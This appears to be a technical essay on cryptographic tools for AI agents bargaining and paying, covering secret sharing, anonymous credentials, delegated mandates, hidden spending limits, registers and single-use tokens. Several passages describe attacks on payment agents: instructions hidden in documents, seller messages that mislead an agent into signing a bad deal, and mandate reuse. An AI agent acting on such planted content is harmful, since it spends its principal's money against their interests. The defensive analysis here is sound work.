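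Small payments can make parties honest about dominated functions but not about reversible ones, unless the parties' bits are correlated. With correlated bits, payments can always make them honest. For example, suppose the other party's bit is 1 with probability 80 percent if yours is 1, and 20 percent if yours is 0. Whenever you report a 1, you receive $1 if the other party also reports a 1 and lose $4 if it doesn't. If the other party is honest, reporting a 1 breaks even on average when your bit is 1 and loses $3 on average when it is 0. Adding a few cents to both outcomes makes honesty strictly better than lying whichever bit you have. In principle, similar bets could discourage shading between a buyer and seller whose valuations both depend on the price of steel, for example. They would need to know the probabilities well and be willing to risk large losses.

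McGrew, Porter and Shoham extended the analysis to parties that also want to hide their own inputs or learn those of others. But in all these models, the parties care only about who knows what. A buyer cares more about getting a low price than a correct answer, so it may lie even if lying leaves it less informed.

### Leaving with the result

Even parties that enter honest figures may not finish the protocol. Many MPC protocols end with each party holding a share of the result, which nobody can read until they exchange shares. Halpern and Teague point out that a party that would rather be the only one to learn the result has no reason to send its share. Its share arrives too late to affect whether the others send theirs, and withholding it may keep them from learning the result. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody sends anything useful in it. The previous round then becomes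 the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Their solution is to hide which round is the last. In a simplified version for three parties, each flips a coin in every round and sends its share only if the coin lands heads. Everyone then has to reveal their coin. If someone withheld a share after heads, the others stop for good. If nobody did and the result isn't out yet, they get fresh shares and try again. A party that withholds its share after heads learns the result alone only if both of the others also got heads, a 1/4 chance. Suppose it values learning the result alone at 3, learning it together with the others at 2, and nobody learning it at 0. Cheating is then worth 0.75 on average, less than the 2 it gets by cooperating.

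When all parties follow the full protocol, either everyone gets the result or no one does. If the coin lands heads with probability α, the protocol takes 5/α³ rounds on average. A fair coin takes 40 rounds, and an α of 1/4, which would deter parties with more to gain from cheating, takes 320. *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) gives a similar protocol for two parties, which Halpern and Teague had thought impossible. Kol and Naor objected that the earlier cryptographic protocols still had an upper limit on their length, though an enormous one, so the backward reasoning still applied. They designed protocols without such a limit.

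All of this assumes that the parties send their shares at the same moment. On an ordinary connection, one message arrives first. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, showed that this lets a party bias a coin toss carried out by exchanging messages. At every point, each side has a fallback result in case the other quits. The two fallbacks are unrelated before any messages are sent and must agree by the end, so they become linked along the way, and a party that quits at the right moment can influence the other's result. If honest parties always agree after r rounds, one of the two can shift the probability of a result by at least 1/(8r + 2). With ten rounds, it can raise the chance of its preferred result from 50 percent to at least 51.2 percent.

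For two decades, cryptographers took this to mean that two parties could compute nothing of interest with complete fairness, meaning that if one gets the result, so does the other. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) disproved this, and one of its examples is checking whether one number is greater than another. Suppose a buyer's valuation and a seller's cost each run from 1 to 4, and the agents want to know whether the valuation is higher. After a preparatory computation, they exchange messages in four rounds. A buyer with a valuation of 3 gets its answer in round 3, and a seller with a cost of 2 gets its answer in round 2.

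Suppose this buyer quits as soon as it has its answer in round 3. If the seller's cost is 1 or 2, the seller already knows that the answer is yes. If its cost is 3 or 4, it hasn't received an answer, but under the protocol it assumes that a buyer who quits in round 3 has a valuation of 3, so it correctly concludes that the answer is no. A similar rule protects the buyer if the seller quits.

The number of rounds grows with the number of possible figures, so a long price list would make this slow. With a price fixed in advance, each side only has to say whether it accepts, and two rounds are enough. The midpoint rule needs more than a yes or no from each side. *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2008) offers a weaker guarantee for functions like this. The agents could also add a third computer, because protocols can guarantee everyone a result if most of the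 participants are honest.

In bargaining, a party that quits once it alone has the result gains little from that immediately, because it still needs the other side to trade. But it may use what it learned to get a better price. Suppose the buyer bids 60, the seller asks 40, and only the buyer learns that the price is the midpoint, 50. The buyer can work out that the ask was 40, quit, and offer 41 directly. If the seller accepts, the buyer saves 9.

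A deposit can make this unprofitable. Both sides put money in escrow before they start, and a party forfeits its deposit to the other side if it quits before the other side has its result. In the example, any deposit above 10 would deter the buyer. The agents have to set the amount before they know the bids, so it should cover the most that either could save by quitting. Dodis and Rabin similarly note that when types are private, the others don't know the payoffs of a party that quits, so they can't easily tell what punishment would be enough to deter it.

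The escrow service also needs a way to tell who quit. It can set a deadline for each message, but a missed deadline doesn't show whether an agent quit on purpose or its server crashed. An agent that loses its connection could forfeit its deposit without learning anything, so the deadlines should leave enough time to reconnect.

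## Proving who an agent represents and what it may agree to

When two agents agree on a price, the seller needs to know that the buyer's agent had authority to accept it. The seller may also need to know something about the buyer, for example that the law allows the buyer to have the goods. Signed records can prove both, but it is hard to do this without revealing the buyer's name or the highest price its agent may pay.

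### A license without a name

Suppose a German laboratory wants its agent to buy a restricted solvent that sellers may supply only to firms with a German license. The laboratory would rather not give its name, because a seller that recognized it could look up how badly it needs the solvent. With an anonymous credential, the agent can prove that its principal has a German license and reveal nothing else.

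David Chaum proposed such credentials in the 1980s, and Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published an efficient system in 2001. Many newer designs use BBS signatures, which grew out of a 2004 scheme by Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham. Here is how a BBS credential works, with the same arithmetic modulo 23 as before. First, the licensing office issues it:

1. The laboratory picks a secret number, 4, and sends the office 3⁴ = 12, with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the exponent. The office will sign this secret without seeing it, which cryptographers call blind issuance.
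2. The office adds the country code for Germany, 2, as an exponent of another base, and multiplies everything by a fixed number. This gives 2 × 12 × 4² = 16.
3. The office's private key is 3. It picks another number, 2, for this credential, and adds the two to get 5. The signature is the number whose fifth power is 16, which is 8. Finding it requires the private key. The office sends the laboratory the 8 and the 2.

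When the agent wants to show the license to a seller, it disguises the signature:

1. It picks a new random number, 7, and computes 8⁷ = 12 and 16⁷/12² = 3. It sends the seller 12 and 3, and reveals the country code.
2. The seller checks that 12 raised to the office's private key is 3. It doesn't have this key, but real BBS signatures use elliptic curves, on which an operation called a pairing allows the check with the public key alone.
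3. The agent proves in zero knowledge that it knows numbers k, e and r for which 3 × 12ᵉ = (2 × 4²)ʳ × 3ᵏʳ. Here they are the laboratory's secret 4, the office's number 2 and the random 7. The seller can compute the part in brackets because it knows the country.

Someone who copied the 12 and the 3 would pass the second step but fail the third. This is an example of selective disclosure because the country is visible while the secret stays hidden.

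If the agent approaches another seller, it picks a new random number, such as 2, and sends 18 and 13. Any licensed firm's signature could have produced either pair, so the two sellers can't use the pairs to tell that they are dealing with the same laboratory, even if the office helps them.

The agent can also prove statements about attributes it keeps hidden. An exact expiry date might identify the laboratory, so the agent proves only that the date is later than today. It can similarly prove that its credential hasn't been revoked. Suppose the credential contains a hidden serial number, 5, and the office has published a list of revoked numbers, 3 and 8. The agent proves that (5 − 3) × (5 − 8) isn't zero. Exponents here count modulo 11, so the product is −6, or 5, and the agent shows that it knows a number, 9, that gives 1 when multiplied by 5. A revoked serial number would make the product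 zero, and no number multiplied by zero gives 1. For long lists, designers often use an accumulator, a single value that represents the whole list.

Cryptography can't keep the laboratory anonymous if few firms hold the license. If only three German firms have it, the seller has a one-in-three chance of guessing which one is buying. The seller will also eventually need a delivery address, which could identify the laboratory, but by then the agents will have agreed on the price.

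### BBS, Camenisch–Lysyanskaya and SD-JWT

SD-JWT, published as RFC 9901, is the credential format furthest along as an internet standard, and it relies on ordinary signatures and hashes. As Oliver (2026) explains in *Delegate SD-JWT*, the issuer hashes each attribute together with a random number and signs the list of hashes. The holder passes on the signed list and reveals only the attributes the other side needs. The credential can also contain the holder's public key, so a copy is useless to anyone without the matching private key.

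| | Camenisch–Lysyanskaya | BBS | SD-JWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only some attributes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prove "later than today" about a hidden date | Yes | Yes | No, unless the issuer included a yes-or-no field |
| Use one credential twice without a link | Yes | Yes | No |
| Basis | RSA in the original version, pairings in a later one | Pairings, with signatures of about 80 bytes | Any common signature |

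Sellers can link uses of an SD-JWT because each seller sees the same signature and public key. The issuer can prevent this by providing a hundred single-use copies, each with its own key, but it could still recognize any copy a seller sent it. SD-JWT's advantage over BBS is that it works with the secure chips already in phones and company servers. Most of these chips can't compute BBS signatures.

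The standards for BBS are less settled. When the World Wide Web Consortium made its general model for digital credentials a full standard in May 2025, its BBS format was still a candidate and the specification of the signature itself was a draft. American Express' *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026) notes that there is no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs between AI agents, and that a proof made with one toolkit may not verify in another. The European Union's digital identity wallets may partly settle the choice of format in practice. McConvey's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (2026) reports that industry groups see the wallets as a foundation for trust in agents, and that the wallets' technical framework is built around SD-JWT and a similar format, mdoc.

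### Lent credentials, multiple agents and curious issuers

The laboratory could lend its license to an unlicensed friend by sharing the secret number. A chip that never releases the secret would prevent this, but the laboratory could still answer sellers' challenges on the friend's behalf. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya suggested making the secret too valuable to share. For example, if the same secret also authorizes orders, a friend who has it can spend the laboratory's money. This doesn't stop the laboratory from answering the challenges itself, but then it is effectively buying the solvent and passing it on, a problem licensing laws also face with paper licenses. Theft is easier to handle because the laboratory wants to report it and the office can then revoke the credential, though the thief can use the credential until that happens.

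Unlinkability also helps a buyer that wants to appear as several buyers. If a seller rejects an offer of 50, the laboratory could send a second agent, posing as another buyer, to test 55. To prevent this, the seller can choose a new base for each negotiation and require every agent to raise it to its principal's secret number. With the base 9, any agent of the laboratory has to show 9⁴ = 6, along with a proof that the exponent is the secret in its credential. The second agent would also show 6, so the seller could tell that both represent the same buyer. In another negotiation with the base 13, the laboratory's number would be 18, and with realistic numbers nobody could connect the two. This works only if the office gives each firm a single credential, and a firm with a licensed subsidiary could still appear twice.

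An issuer that wants to know where its credentials are used can't find out from BBS proofs, but it has other ways. If sellers ask the office whether a license is still valid, the office learns who is buying and when, so a revocation list that anyone can download is better. The office could also sign each firm's credential with a different private key, and sellers would then recognize the firm by the public key needed for the check. The laboratory's agent should therefore make sure that the office uses one published key for everyone.

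### From principal to agent to sub-agent

A license shows that the laboratory may buy the solvent, but the seller also needs evidence that this agent may buy it on the laboratory's behalf. The laboratory provides that evidence by signing a mandate for the agent. The agent may then pass part of its authority to another agent, such as one that specializes in freight.

| | Laboratory to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to freight agent |
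|---|---|---|
| Scope | Buy the solvent and have it delivered | Arrange the delivery |
| Limit | $70,000 in total | $5,000 |
| Valid until | June 30 | June 20 |
| Further delegation | One level | None |
| Signed with | The laboratory's key | The purchasing agent's key |

Each mandate contains the public key of the agent that receives it. The carrier checks that the laboratory signed the first mandate, that the key named there signed the second, and that the freight agent holds the private key matching the one named in the second. It also checks that the second mandate grants no more than the first in any row. Oliver's draft, written at Google, extends SD-JWT to chains like this one and lets each agent hide the parts that the next party doesn't need.

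Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, states the rule formally. If a mandate has the scope Σ, the conditions Γ and the period of validity V, a sub-mandate is valid only if

Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and V′ ⊆ V.

A sub-agent may do no more than the agent that delegated to it, must meet at least the same conditions, and can't keep its authority for longer. If the principal wanted a human to confirm an action, agents further down the chain can't take that action without confirmation.

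This rule doesn't limit total spending across sub-mandates. The purchasing agent could hire twenty freight agents and give each of them $5,000. Each sub-mandate would be narrower than the original, but together they would allow $100,000 of spending. Enforcing a total requires a running count, which a proxy server between the agent and the services it uses can keep in Racioppi's design. The proxy compares each request with the mandate and permits it, refuses it or asks a person, without involving a language model. But Racioppi lists how such totals interact with delegation as an open design question, and reports no measurements of the system.

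The proxy also handles revocation. The laboratory withdraws a mandate by signing a notice, and the proxy refuses all requests if its list of these notices is too old. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) would instead record revocations on a blockchain, where every seller can see them. With either method, the agent may still close a deal between the withdrawal and the next check. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk. A July 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the body behind many internet standards, proposes credentials that each authorize one declared action and expire within seconds. If a seller tricks such an agent with instructions hidden in a document, the agent can use its credential only for the action it had already declared. A negotiator would need a new credential for each offer.

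### Mandates in payment protocols

Payment companies have done the most to turn these ideas into products. Google released the first version of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and added purchases without a human present in April 2026. According to the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, such a purchase has these steps:

1. The user approves a set of limits on a screen that no language model controls. The signed result is an open mandate, which also contains the agent's public key.
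2. The agent finds a product, and the merchant signs the final order.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate that contains a hash of this order, so nobody can apply it to a different one.
4. The merchant checks that the order falls within the user's limits on what to buy. The user's payment provider checks the limits on payment and releases the money.

The agent isn't supposed to reuse an open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt. Because AP2 treats agents as potential attackers, someone else has to enforce this rule. The payment provider is well placed to do so because it sees every payment, while sellers that negotiate separately with the same agent do not. AP2 also leaves delegation from one agent to another for later.

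Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a companion format developed with Google, links a user credential that lasts about a year, a mandate that lasts one to 30 days, and a final authorization that lasts about five minutes. Software enforces limits on the amount and the merchant but treats the brand, color and size only as background information. A user who asked for a red racket is therefore better protected against a high price than against receiving a blue racket. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says AP2 defines what the user consented to and Verifiable Intent provides the evidence for it.

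Both are now at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is turning both into common specifications, according to the alliance. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has published its own draft framework. It would let the companies that handle a card payment see what the consumer authorized the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

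An agent can sign a valid mandate for a bad deal. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and carried out attacks covering all eight. The attacker didn't need to forge a signature, because the mandates don't protect the product listings and messages that the agent reads before it signs. For example, a seller could convince an agent with a $70,000 limit that $69,000 is a bargain for something other sellers offer at $55,000, and the agent's signed mandate would pass every check.

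### Offering 55 under a hidden limit of 70

AP2's spending limit is also unsuited to bargaining, because the agent can't hide it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the agent hide the names of other permitted merchants, but not the maximum amount. The agent sends this mandate to whoever handles the payment, and only after agreeing on a price with the merchant. But the protocol lets a merchant process its own payments or act as a payment provider, and such a merchant could learn the limit in time for the next purchase. In the documentation's example, an agent with a limit of $200 pays $199, so the merchant could have gained at most $1 by knowing the limit.

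The laboratory can avoid this by sealing the limit. In thousands of dollars, the limit is 70 and the agent wants to offer 55.

1. The laboratory computes the seal C = g⁷⁰hˢ, where s is a random number. It signs a mandate that contains C, the agent's public key, the product and an expiry date, and tells the agent the 70 and s.
2. The agent sends the seller the mandate and a signed offer of 55.
3. The seller divides the seal by g⁵⁵. This gives g¹⁵hˢ, a seal on the difference between the limit and the offer, though the seller doesn't know that the difference is 15.
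4. The agent writes 15 in binary with seven digits, 0001111, and seals each digit. It proves in zero knowledge that each seal contains a 0 or a 1, and that together the digits make up the number in the seller's seal.

Seven binary digits can represent only numbers from 0 to 127, so the difference isn't negative and the offer is within the limit. If the agent had offered 75, the difference would have been −5. In modular arithmetic, −5 is the same as the modulus minus 5, which is far too large for seven digits when the modulus is a realistic size.

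The number of digits has to be fixed in advance. Four digits would be enough for 15, but the seller would then know that the difference is at most 15 and the limit at most 70.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a more general proof. It is meant to show that a particular agent made a particular request and that the request satisfies a particular policy under the current circumstances, without revealing the agent's private attributes. The prototype covers the agent, the request and a fixed policy, but not yet the circumstances. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, it took an average of 0.35 seconds to make a proof and 0.31 seconds to check it, including the time to start the software. Each proof was 805 bytes long. American Express gives a range of seconds to minutes for zero-knowledge proofs in general,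 which would still be fast enough to use between two offers.

The prototype has only 531 constraints, the simple equations into which such systems translate a statement. It identifies the request by a SHA-256 hash, which usually takes tens of thousands of constraints to compute inside a proof. The hash was presumably computed outside the proof, which would make the link between the request and the policy weaker than in the formal model. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández didn't test chains of delegation. They also stress that proving a request is permitted doesn't show that the agent then carries out the same request. This matters less for an offer, because the signed offer is itself the act the seller relies on.

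A firm may want to hide a whole set of rules, not just one number. Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026), in *ERC-8354*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, propose a proof that the secret rules permit an action. Each proof expires and works only once. The firm publishes a hash of its rules, with a random number added before hashing if they are simple enough to guess. Fatonie and colleagues warn that the proof doesn't show that the rules are any good, since a rule that permits everything would also pass. This hardly matters to a seller, which only needs to know that the rules are the laboratory's own, but it matters a great deal to a regulator that wants to know whether the agent is under control.

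In each of these designs, the agent should prove only that its own offers are within the limit. If it also answered questions about amounts the seller chose, the seller could find any limit from 0 to 127 in seven questions by asking about 64, then 96 or 32 depending on the answer, and so on. The agent can still offer 55 to two sellers at once, and both proofs will be valid even though the laboratory authorized only 70 in total. A seller can guard against this by asking the agent to put the money in escrow when it makes the offer.

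The proof lets the seller count on 55, but it can't be sure that the laboratory won't go above 70. A cap works as a strategic commitment only if the laboratory can't issue another mandate.

### Valid signatures and the power to bind

To enforce the deal, a seller needs a contract with the laboratory, and a correct signature may not create one. An employee who can approve at most $10,000 could still use the laboratory's key to sign a mandate for $70,000. The chain of signatures should therefore start further back, for example with a company register that certifies who the directors are. A director then signs the employee's authority, and the employee signs the agent's. The chain still doesn't protect the seller if someone has stolen the director's key.

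The law may also bind the laboratory to more than it signed. In many legal systems, a principal that leads others to believe its agent has certain powers can't later rely on a limit it kept secret. If the agent offered 75, a seller that had dealt with it before might be able to enforce the offer. The laboratory can reduce this risk by announcing that its agent's offers count only with a valid proof. A seller that accepts an offer without one then has little reason to think it was authorized. A similar problem arises if the laboratory revokes the agent's mandate and a seller accepts an offer before it could have heard about the revocation.

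Traditional agency law assumes that the agent is a person. American law generally treats software as a tool of whoever uses it, and most states have a statute under which automated systems can form contracts that no human has reviewed. Racioppi modeled mandates on the mandate contract in the Italian civil code so that lawyers would recognize the rules on scope, delegation and later approval by the principal. But Racioppi concedes that courts haven't settled whether signing a mandate file legally grants authority.

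Enforcement is even harder when the principal is anonymous, because the seller doesn't know whom to sue. The agent can encrypt the laboratory's name so that only an arbitrator can read it, and prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted name matches the one in the license. The arbitrator decrypts it only if there is a dispute. Without such an arrangement, the seller would be wise to insist on advance payment. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the question of who is behind an agent, and how to confirm it, was still unresolved (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

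### Facts that an issuer creates

Despite these problems, identity and authority are much easier to prove than valuations, because the signer makes the fact true by signing and so can't be wrong about it. A laboratory has a license once the licensing office grants it, and the laboratory's agent has authority to spend 70 once the laboratory signs the mandate. An auditor who signs a statement about a production cost, however, is describing something that happened elsewhere, and may have seen false invoices.

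No issuer can do this for a valuation. If the laboratory signed and dated a statement that the solvent is worth 60 to it, the statement would still be cheap talk, because signing it wouldn't make the solvent worth 60 to the laboratory.

The advantage covers only what the issuer has the power to decide. The office can license the laboratory to buy the solvent, but it can't ensure that the laboratory is careful or that the solvent stays in Germany. If the office granted the license on the basis of false papers, the laboratory is still licensed until the office finds out, and the seller usually has to check only that the laboratory is licensed.

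In this evidence structure, an unlicensed firm can't present a license unless someone lends it one, and an agent authorized to agree to at most 50 can't prove that it may agree to 55.

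## Proving absence, completeness and the whole truth

Signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation can stop an AI agent from proving something false, but they don't make it disclose all its evidence. A seller can prove that one inspector found nothing wrong with its robot and not mention a second inspector who found a fault. How much the buyer should worry depends on what it can infer from the seller's silence and whether the seller can prove it has withheld nothing.

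### What a silent seller may be hiding

If a seller may have no inspection report, a buyer can't simply assume the worst when the seller stays silent. Ronald Dye modeled this case in 1985. A seller with no report can't show that it has none, like the traveller in Bull and Watson's example who found no coin.

Suppose the robot's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer pays whatever quality it expects. The seller has a report with probability p, and otherwise doesn't know the quality either. A seller with a report shows it only if this earns more than silence, so it hides every report below some threshold T, which is also the price of a robot without a report. Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general condition for T, which in this case becomes

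T = ((1 − p) × 1/2 + pT × T/2) / ((1 − p) + pT).

The right-hand side is the average quality of silent sellers. A share 1 − p of all sellers have no report, and their robots have an average quality of 1/2. A share pT are hiding a report, and theirs average T/2. If s is the square root of 1 − p, the solution is

T = s/(1 + s).

With p = 0.75, s is 1/2 and the threshold is 1/3. Out of 100 sellers, 25 have no report and another 25 hide one. The first group's robots average 1/2 and the second group's average 1/6, so the buyer pays 1/3 for a robot from either group.

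| Sellers with a report | They hide it if quality is below | Silent sellers, out of all sellers | Sellers hiding a report, out of silent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even when 99 percent of sellers have a report, the worst of them can withhold theirs and pass as one of the few who have none. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) notes that full unraveling is the limiting case in which the seller is certain to have evidence.

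Sellers without a report lose money because of this. In the example, they get 1/3 for robots that are worth 1/2 on average. If they could prove they have no report, they would get 1/2, and the buyer would know that anyone still silent was hiding something. Unraveling would then start again, and the threshold would fall to 0. As in ordinary unraveling, the average price would stay the same, and money would only move from sellers with bad reports to sellers with none.

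Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug companies, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company has trial results yet. It suits earnings forecasts less well, since a firm almost always knows something about its own earnings.

### Finding a gap in a register

A seller could prove that it has no report if every inspector had to enter every report in a register. The same idea works for debts. Suppose company 6 is selling a robot, and the buyer wants to be sure that no lender has a claim on the company's machines. A registry lists loans secured on machines. Each entry has two digits, the first for the borrower and the second for the loan, and the entries so far are 12, 41, 45 and 80.

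The registry sorts the entries and builds a Merkle tree, much as an exchange does with its customers' balances. A real registry would use a secure hash function, but the toy function H(a, b) = a² + 3b modulo 101 is enough to show the steps.

1. The registry hashes each entry with its position in the list. This gives H(1, 12) = 37, H(2, 41) = 26, H(3, 45) = 43 and H(4, 80) = 54.
2. It hashes these in pairs, which gives H(37, 26) = 33 and H(43, 54) = 92.
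3. It hashes the two results together, which gives H(33, 92) = 52. This is the root, and the registry signs it together with the date and the number of entries.
4. Company 6 shows the buyer the entries 45 and 80, their positions 3 and 4, and the hash 33. The buyer recomputes 43, 54, 92 and 52, and checks the signature.

An entry for company 6 would fall between 45 and 80, but these are in positions 3 and 4, so there is no room for one. Company 4 can't use this method to hide its loan 45, because the entries on either side, 41 and 80, are in positions 2 and 4. But it can give a completeness proof, which proves that the records it shows are all its records in the register. Showing 12, 41, 45 and 80 in four consecutive positions proves that 41 and 45 are its only loans there. An entry for company 9 would come after the last entry, so company 9 shows that 80 is in position 4 and that the register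 has only four entries.

*A BUD You Can Count On* (Ranchal-Pedrosa, Littley and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of tree for blockchain records. The proofs stay short because doubling the register adds only one hash to each path. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs of AI agents' actions, cites a design whose proofs are 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

The registry has to sort the list correctly. If it put entry 65 at the front, company 6 could still show 45 and 80 as neighboring entries. Anyone with a copy of the register would notice the misplaced entry. If the entries are confidential, the registry can prove in zero knowledge that they are in order. Company 6 can also keep other firms' loans private by proving only that two neighboring entries exist, one below 60 and one above 69.

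An accumulator does the same job with a single number instead of a tree. Suppose the registry gives every firm a prime number, and the firms with loans have 3, 5, 7 and 13. It publishes

A = g^(3 × 5 × 7 × 13) = g¹³⁶⁵,

modulo a large number whose factors nobody knows. A firm with the prime 11 can show that it isn't on the list because dividing 1365 by 11 leaves a remainder: 1365 = 124 × 11 + 1. It sends d = g¹²⁴, and the buyer checks that d¹¹ × g = A. If 11 were on the list, the division would leave no remainder, and cryptographers assume that nobody could then compute a d that passes such a check. The proof is equally short for four entries and four million.

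### Old copies and double books

A root from April can't show that company 6 didn't borrow in May. *BVI* (2026), a proposal for verifying identity claims, points out that whoever serves a signed file can silently replace it with an older version. The buyer can insist on a root that the registry signed today, but the registry itself might delete the record of a loan as a favor to the borrower.

Transparency logs make this harder. The operator adds new entries at the end, regularly signs the root, and can prove that it hasn't changed any old entries. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Suppose the four loans above were the first entries in a log, with root 52, and the next four entries have the combined hash 9. The new root is H(52, 9) = 4. Anyone who kept the old root needs only the 9 to check that the new log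 begins with the old one.

But a log in order of arrival is no good for proving absence, because an entry for company 6 could be anywhere in it. Ranchal-Pedrosa and colleagues sort the changes within each block of a blockchain and link every change to the previous change of the same item. If company 6's record changed in block 10 and the change in block 40 links back to block 10, the record didn't change in between. A firm that needs fresh evidence can pay to have its unchanged record written again, which creates a new link. They warn that absence from one block shows only that the item didn't change in that block.

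A dishonest operator can also keep two logs, one that includes the loan for lenders to see and one that omits it for buyers. Each log would pass every check on its own. A lender and a buyer can uncover this by comparing the signed roots of their logs. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifying chat transcripts, notes that such incompatible histories usually indicate deliberate deception. AI agents could compare roots automatically before every deal. *BVI* instead puts its records on a public blockchain so no single operator decides their order, though it calls transparency logs a genuine alternative.

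When the operator of a certificate log accepts a certificate, it first signs a promise to add it, so the certificate may be missing from the log for a while. According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), that promise covers only certain fields of the certificate, and other parties can't hold the operator liable for the remaining fields.

### What never enters the register

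A completeness proof covers only the register it was made for. A company may owe money to its owner's brother under an unregistered contract, and a buyer may have a bank account it doesn't mention. If firms can choose what to register, a complete list of their entries contains only what they chose to include.

Making entry in a register compulsory helps if someone enforces it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to submit their results to the American authorities within a year. Only 41 percent met that deadline, so a missing result in such a register is weak evidence that no trial took place.

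Registers are strongest when a record has no force until it is entered. In Germany, a sale of land transfers ownership only once the land register records it, so a secret contract of sale doesn't make anyone else the owner. There are exceptions, such as heirs, who own the land before the register shows it. Under American law, if a lender hasn't filed a public notice of its claim on business equipment, a buyer who pays for the equipment and takes delivery without knowing about the loan usually gets it free of the claim. Major browsers reject website certificates that come without a log operator's promise to log them, so an attacker gains little from keeping a false certificate out of the logs.

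In such cases the buyer only needs to know that the lender couldn't take the robot even if a secret loan exists, and the lack of an entry in the register is good evidence of that.

This solution doesn't work for facts that matter whether or not the law recognizes them. A rebate lowers the seller's cost even if nobody registers it. The seller and its supplier could sign a contract that makes unregistered rebates unenforceable, but a supplier that wants to keep a good customer might pay them anyway.

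### Tokens that work only once

A party may also hide that it has already used a record elsewhere, as when a buyer promises the same $60,000 to two sellers. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, describe a token that prevents this. They designed it for services that sell access to software, but a bank could use it as follows (in thousands of dollars):

1. The buyer picks a random number called a nullifier. The bank signs it together with the buyer's balance of 100, without seeing the nullifier.
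2. To reserve 60 for a purchase, the buyer reveals the nullifier and proves in zero knowledge that it has a signed token with this nullifier and a balance of at least 60.
3. The bank checks that the nullifier isn't on its list of used ones and adds it. It then signs a new token for the remaining 40, with a new nullifier that it again doesn't see.

If the buyer tries to reuse the first token, it has to reveal the same nullifier, so the bank refuses. The bank can't tell which customer is spending, even when it refuses a token. The issuer can also return part of a payment, so the bank could release the 60 if talks fail. Only the issuer can check these tokens, so a seller would have to contact the bank before relying on one.

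David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor proposed digital cash in 1988 for sellers who can't contact the bank in time. It identifies anyone who spends the same coin twice. Later versions do this by hiding the spender's identity in a straight line. Suppose the buyer's identity is 4 and its coin contains the line 4 + 9x, sealed so that it can't change. Each seller sends a random x and gets the corresponding value modulo 23. The first seller sends 2 and receives 22, which could have come from a buyer with any identity. If the buyer spends the coin again and the second seller sends 5, that seller receives 3. The two answers determine the line. Its slope modulo 23 is (3 − 22)/(5 − 2) = 9, so the identity is 22 − 9 × 2 = 4. The bank can then punish the buyer, but by then both sellers have relied on the same money.

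### Proving that there is no second mandate

Mandates need similar protection. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (February 2026) pointed out that Google's Agent Payments Protocol didn't require anyone to check whether an agent had already used a mandate. They simulated attacks that reused mandates or redirected them to other merchants. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while one that also kept a list of used numbers and tied each mandate to its merchant and task stopped them all. The second verifier's average delay was about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second.

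The April version of AP2 addressed this. In Aviv and colleagues' summary, it requires that a mandate for a specific order authorize only one purchase. A more general mandate can authorize several only if its terms allow reuse and the total stays within its limits.

These rules don't stop a firm whose agent has a cap of 50 from sending a second agent with a cap of 80. To rule this out, the firm could announce that only mandates in a certain register bind it, and prove that the register contains just one mandate for this robot.

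This works less well than a register of loans. An unregistered loan threatens the robot's buyer, who is glad that the law ignores it. But a seller would welcome an unregistered offer of 80. If both sides want the deal, they can sign a new contract, and nobody will object that the second agent had no valid mandate.

The proof also holds only up to the date of the root. The firm could register a second mandate tomorrow unless the registry has promised to refuse it. Similarly, a buyer who searches the land register in England gets 30 working days during which later entries can't take priority over the purchase. A mandate registry could refuse any second mandate for the same robot until the end of June. The firm's directors could still sign a contract themselves, so the cap also needs a penalty, like the bet Schelling's house buyer makes.

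### The best of twenty tests

A party can also repeat a test until it gets a result it likes. Suppose a good robot passes a test 95 percent of the time and a bad one passes 5 percent of the time by luck. A buyer who starts out thinking the robot is equally likely to be good or bad should be 95 percent sure it is good after it passes its only test. But if the seller runs the test twenty times and shows one pass, a bad robot has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, chance of producing the same evidence. The buyer should then be only 61 percent sure. The pass would still be misleading if an auditor or a TEE signed every result, because the seller could choose to show only the pass.

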